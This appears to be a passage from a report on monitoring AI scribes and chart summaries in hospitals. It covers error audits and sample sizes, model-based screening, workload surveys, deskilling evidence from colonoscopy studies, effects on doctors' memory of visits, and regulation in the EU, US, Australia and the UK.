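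An auditor needs a reliable source to check a summary against. Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), describes a scribe that wrote "Continue tacrolimus" after she and her patient had decided to stop the drug because of serious side effects. An auditor who read only the note would have had no reason to doubt it. The Swedish scribe stores no audio, which protects patients' privacy but leaves auditors without a recording to check.

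Samples also need to be large enough to detect a change in the error rate. Suppose 2% of signed notes contain a serious error, and a hospital audits 100 notes a month and investigates whenever it finds five or more with serious errors. It would investigate in about 5% of months even if nothing had changed. If the true rate doubled to 4%, it would investigate in only 37% of months, though the chance of at least one investigation within three months would be 75%. Hospitals that can't audit more notes can combine several months of results, but they would notice a problem later.

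Language models can screen many more notes than people can. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) used both clinical staff and a model to assess summaries in live use at Guy's and St Thomas' Hospital in London. The paper also examines cases where the judging model may be less accurate than the model that wrote the summary. A hospital could use a model to select suspicious notes for people to read, but it would still need a random sample to estimate how many errors the model misses.

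### Workload surveys and triggers for action

Repeated workload surveys can show whether the benefit lasts. They should start before the launch and ask the same questions about the same task each time. The average may improve only because unhappy users have stopped answering, so it helps to follow the same people over time. The average may also get worse for reasons unrelated to the text of the summaries. Grolleau and colleagues warn that managers could respond to an easier workload by giving doctors more patients, which could cancel out the benefit.

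Before it sees any monitoring results, a hospital should decide which results would trigger action. For example, Afshar and colleagues set the minimum acceptable use of their scribe at 48%, three standard deviations below the average among early users, and used this limit to allocate licences. Statistical limits like this detect unusual behaviour, but they don't help if the usual behaviour is unsafe, so limits for serious errors should depend on how much harm the errors could do. The triggers below are illustrative, since no study has established the right values.

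| Indicator | Possible trigger | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts signed without edits | A clinician's share doubles within three months | Audit a sample of those notes before drawing conclusions about the clinician |
| Review time for the length of text | More than 10% of summaries signed faster than a person could read them | Check whether the logs miss reading on other screens |
| Source openings | No more openings for recently discharged patients than for others | Test whether the links work and ask clinicians how they check |
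| Audit of signed notes | One error that could cause permanent harm, or five serious errors in 100 notes | Correct the records, search for the same fault elsewhere and suspend the affected use if it recurs |
| Workload survey | Average returns to its level before the launch | Look at patient numbers, staffing and time spent verifying |

The hospital should test each update separately. It can run the new version on a fixed set of old charts, including charts like Mrs Hale's, for which clinicians have already listed the essential facts. It also needs to record which version produced each summary so that staff can tell whether a change in the indicators began with the update. Once or twice a year, clinicians could review drafts with planted errors in a training copy of the record, because planting errors in live drafts would endanger patients.

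### Effects on skill

UCSF's monitoring platform is also meant to track deskilling. The best-known clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those performed without it in the three months after.

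| Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|
| Before AI was available | 226 of 795 (28.4%) |
| After its introduction, performed without AI | 145 of 648 (22.4%) |
| After its introduction, performed with AI | 186 of 734 (25.3%) |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall. Budzyń and colleagues think regular use of AI may have made doctors less attentive and less motivated when they worked without it.

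The cause is disputed because the study was observational. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so a heavier workload could have lowered detection. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. Detection with AI was lower than it had been before AI was introduced, which is surprising if the software helped and nothing else changed. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have kept the skill but searched less actively, which would be easier to reverse.

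Colonoscopy depends on visual search, so the size of the fall can't be applied to reading charts. The comparable skill for Dr Amin is finding the few lines that matter among hundreds of notes. Experienced doctors might lose some of that skill if they stop practising it, and trainees who have always had summaries might never learn it.

In *Beyond Time Saved*, Ekstrom (2026) found no long-term studies comparing the skills of trainees with different exposure to AI. She proposes following trainees in programs that adopt scribes early and in similar programs that adopt them later, and testing both groups at intervals with the AI switched off. Worse notes and reasoning among the heavier users would suggest the tool had replaced practice, while equal or better results would suggest it had supported learning. For chart summaries, trainees could prepare for a visit from the full record, and researchers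 could count the important facts they find.

### Memory for notes written by a machine

AHRQ's worry that scribes will weaken doctors' memory of their patients comes from the generation effect: people remember information better when they produce it than when they only read it. Slamecka and Graf demonstrated this in *The Generation Effect* (1978) by having some participants complete words from cues and others read the same words. Bertsch, Pesta and colleagues (2007) combined 86 studies in *The generation effect: A meta-analytic review* and found an average advantage of 0.40 standard deviations. If memory scores follow a normal curve, the average person who produced the material would outscore about 66% of those who only read it.

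A doctor who writes her own note has to decide what mattered and put it into words, and a scribe takes over that work. But most of the experiments used simple materials such as word lists, whereas a doctor who has examined a patient and chosen a treatment has already thought a lot about the case. Rewriting part of a draft may also preserve some of the effect. A scribe could even improve her memory of the visit if it lets her listen without typing.

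Researchers could test how an AI scribe affects doctors' memory of a visit by randomly assigning visits to a scribe or to ordinary documentation. A day later, they would ask the doctor to recall, without the note, what had changed in the patient's treatment and what remained undecided. The result would matter most where doctors often have to act from memory, such as during a phone call or a hurried handover.

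### What authorities require

Legal requirements depend heavily on whether a tool counts as a medical device, and the criteria differ between countries. Sanmark and colleagues note that the Swedish scribe is a class I device under EU law, the lowest risk class, while US authorities generally don't treat scribes as devices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and remain aware of automation bias. It doesn't set a minimum share of errors that those people must catch. In the prescribing experiment, most students missed unflagged errors despite a warning to double-check, which suggests that awareness alone may achieve little.

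These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Even then, Article 14 may not cover every summary tool. A medical device counts as high-risk under the Act only if an outside body has to assess it. Makers certify most class I devices themselves, so a scribe in that class would probably not be covered. EU device rules generally put software intended to inform diagnosis or treatment in a higher class, so a chart summary sold for that purpose could be covered.

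In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* in January 2026. Under the law it interprets, some software for clinicians is not a device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it. Source links may help a product meet this condition. But the condition requires only that Dr Amin be able to check the basis, so a product can meet it even if she never does.

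For tools that are medical devices, the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends that makers test the tasks in which a user's mistake could cause serious harm, with at least 15 participants from each group of users. Such a test can reveal a confusing screen, but it is too small to measure a low rate of missed errors. Even if none of 15 participants made a mistake, the true rate could be as high as about 18%.

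Australia has addressed scribes more directly. Medical Economics (2026) quotes 2025 safety guidance from the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, which warns that clinicians are susceptible to automation bias when they accept a scribe's output. The country's device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, treats a scribe as a medical device if it suggests diagnoses or treatments that the clinician didn't mention, but not if it only transcribes and summarizes the conversation.

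In the UK, NHS England's 2025 guidance on ambient scribes says that using generative AI to summarize would probably make a tool a medical device, while a tool that only produces a transcript is unlikely to be one. The argument for treating summarizing tools as devices is that a summary determines what the next doctor sees, so leaving out that an anticoagulant was stopped can affect treatment as much as bad advice. The main objection is that a scribe only documents decisions the clinician has already made. Device status would not show that a tool is safe, because the makers of most class I devices in the UK certify their own products. A hospital would still have to measure how many errors its clinicians miss.
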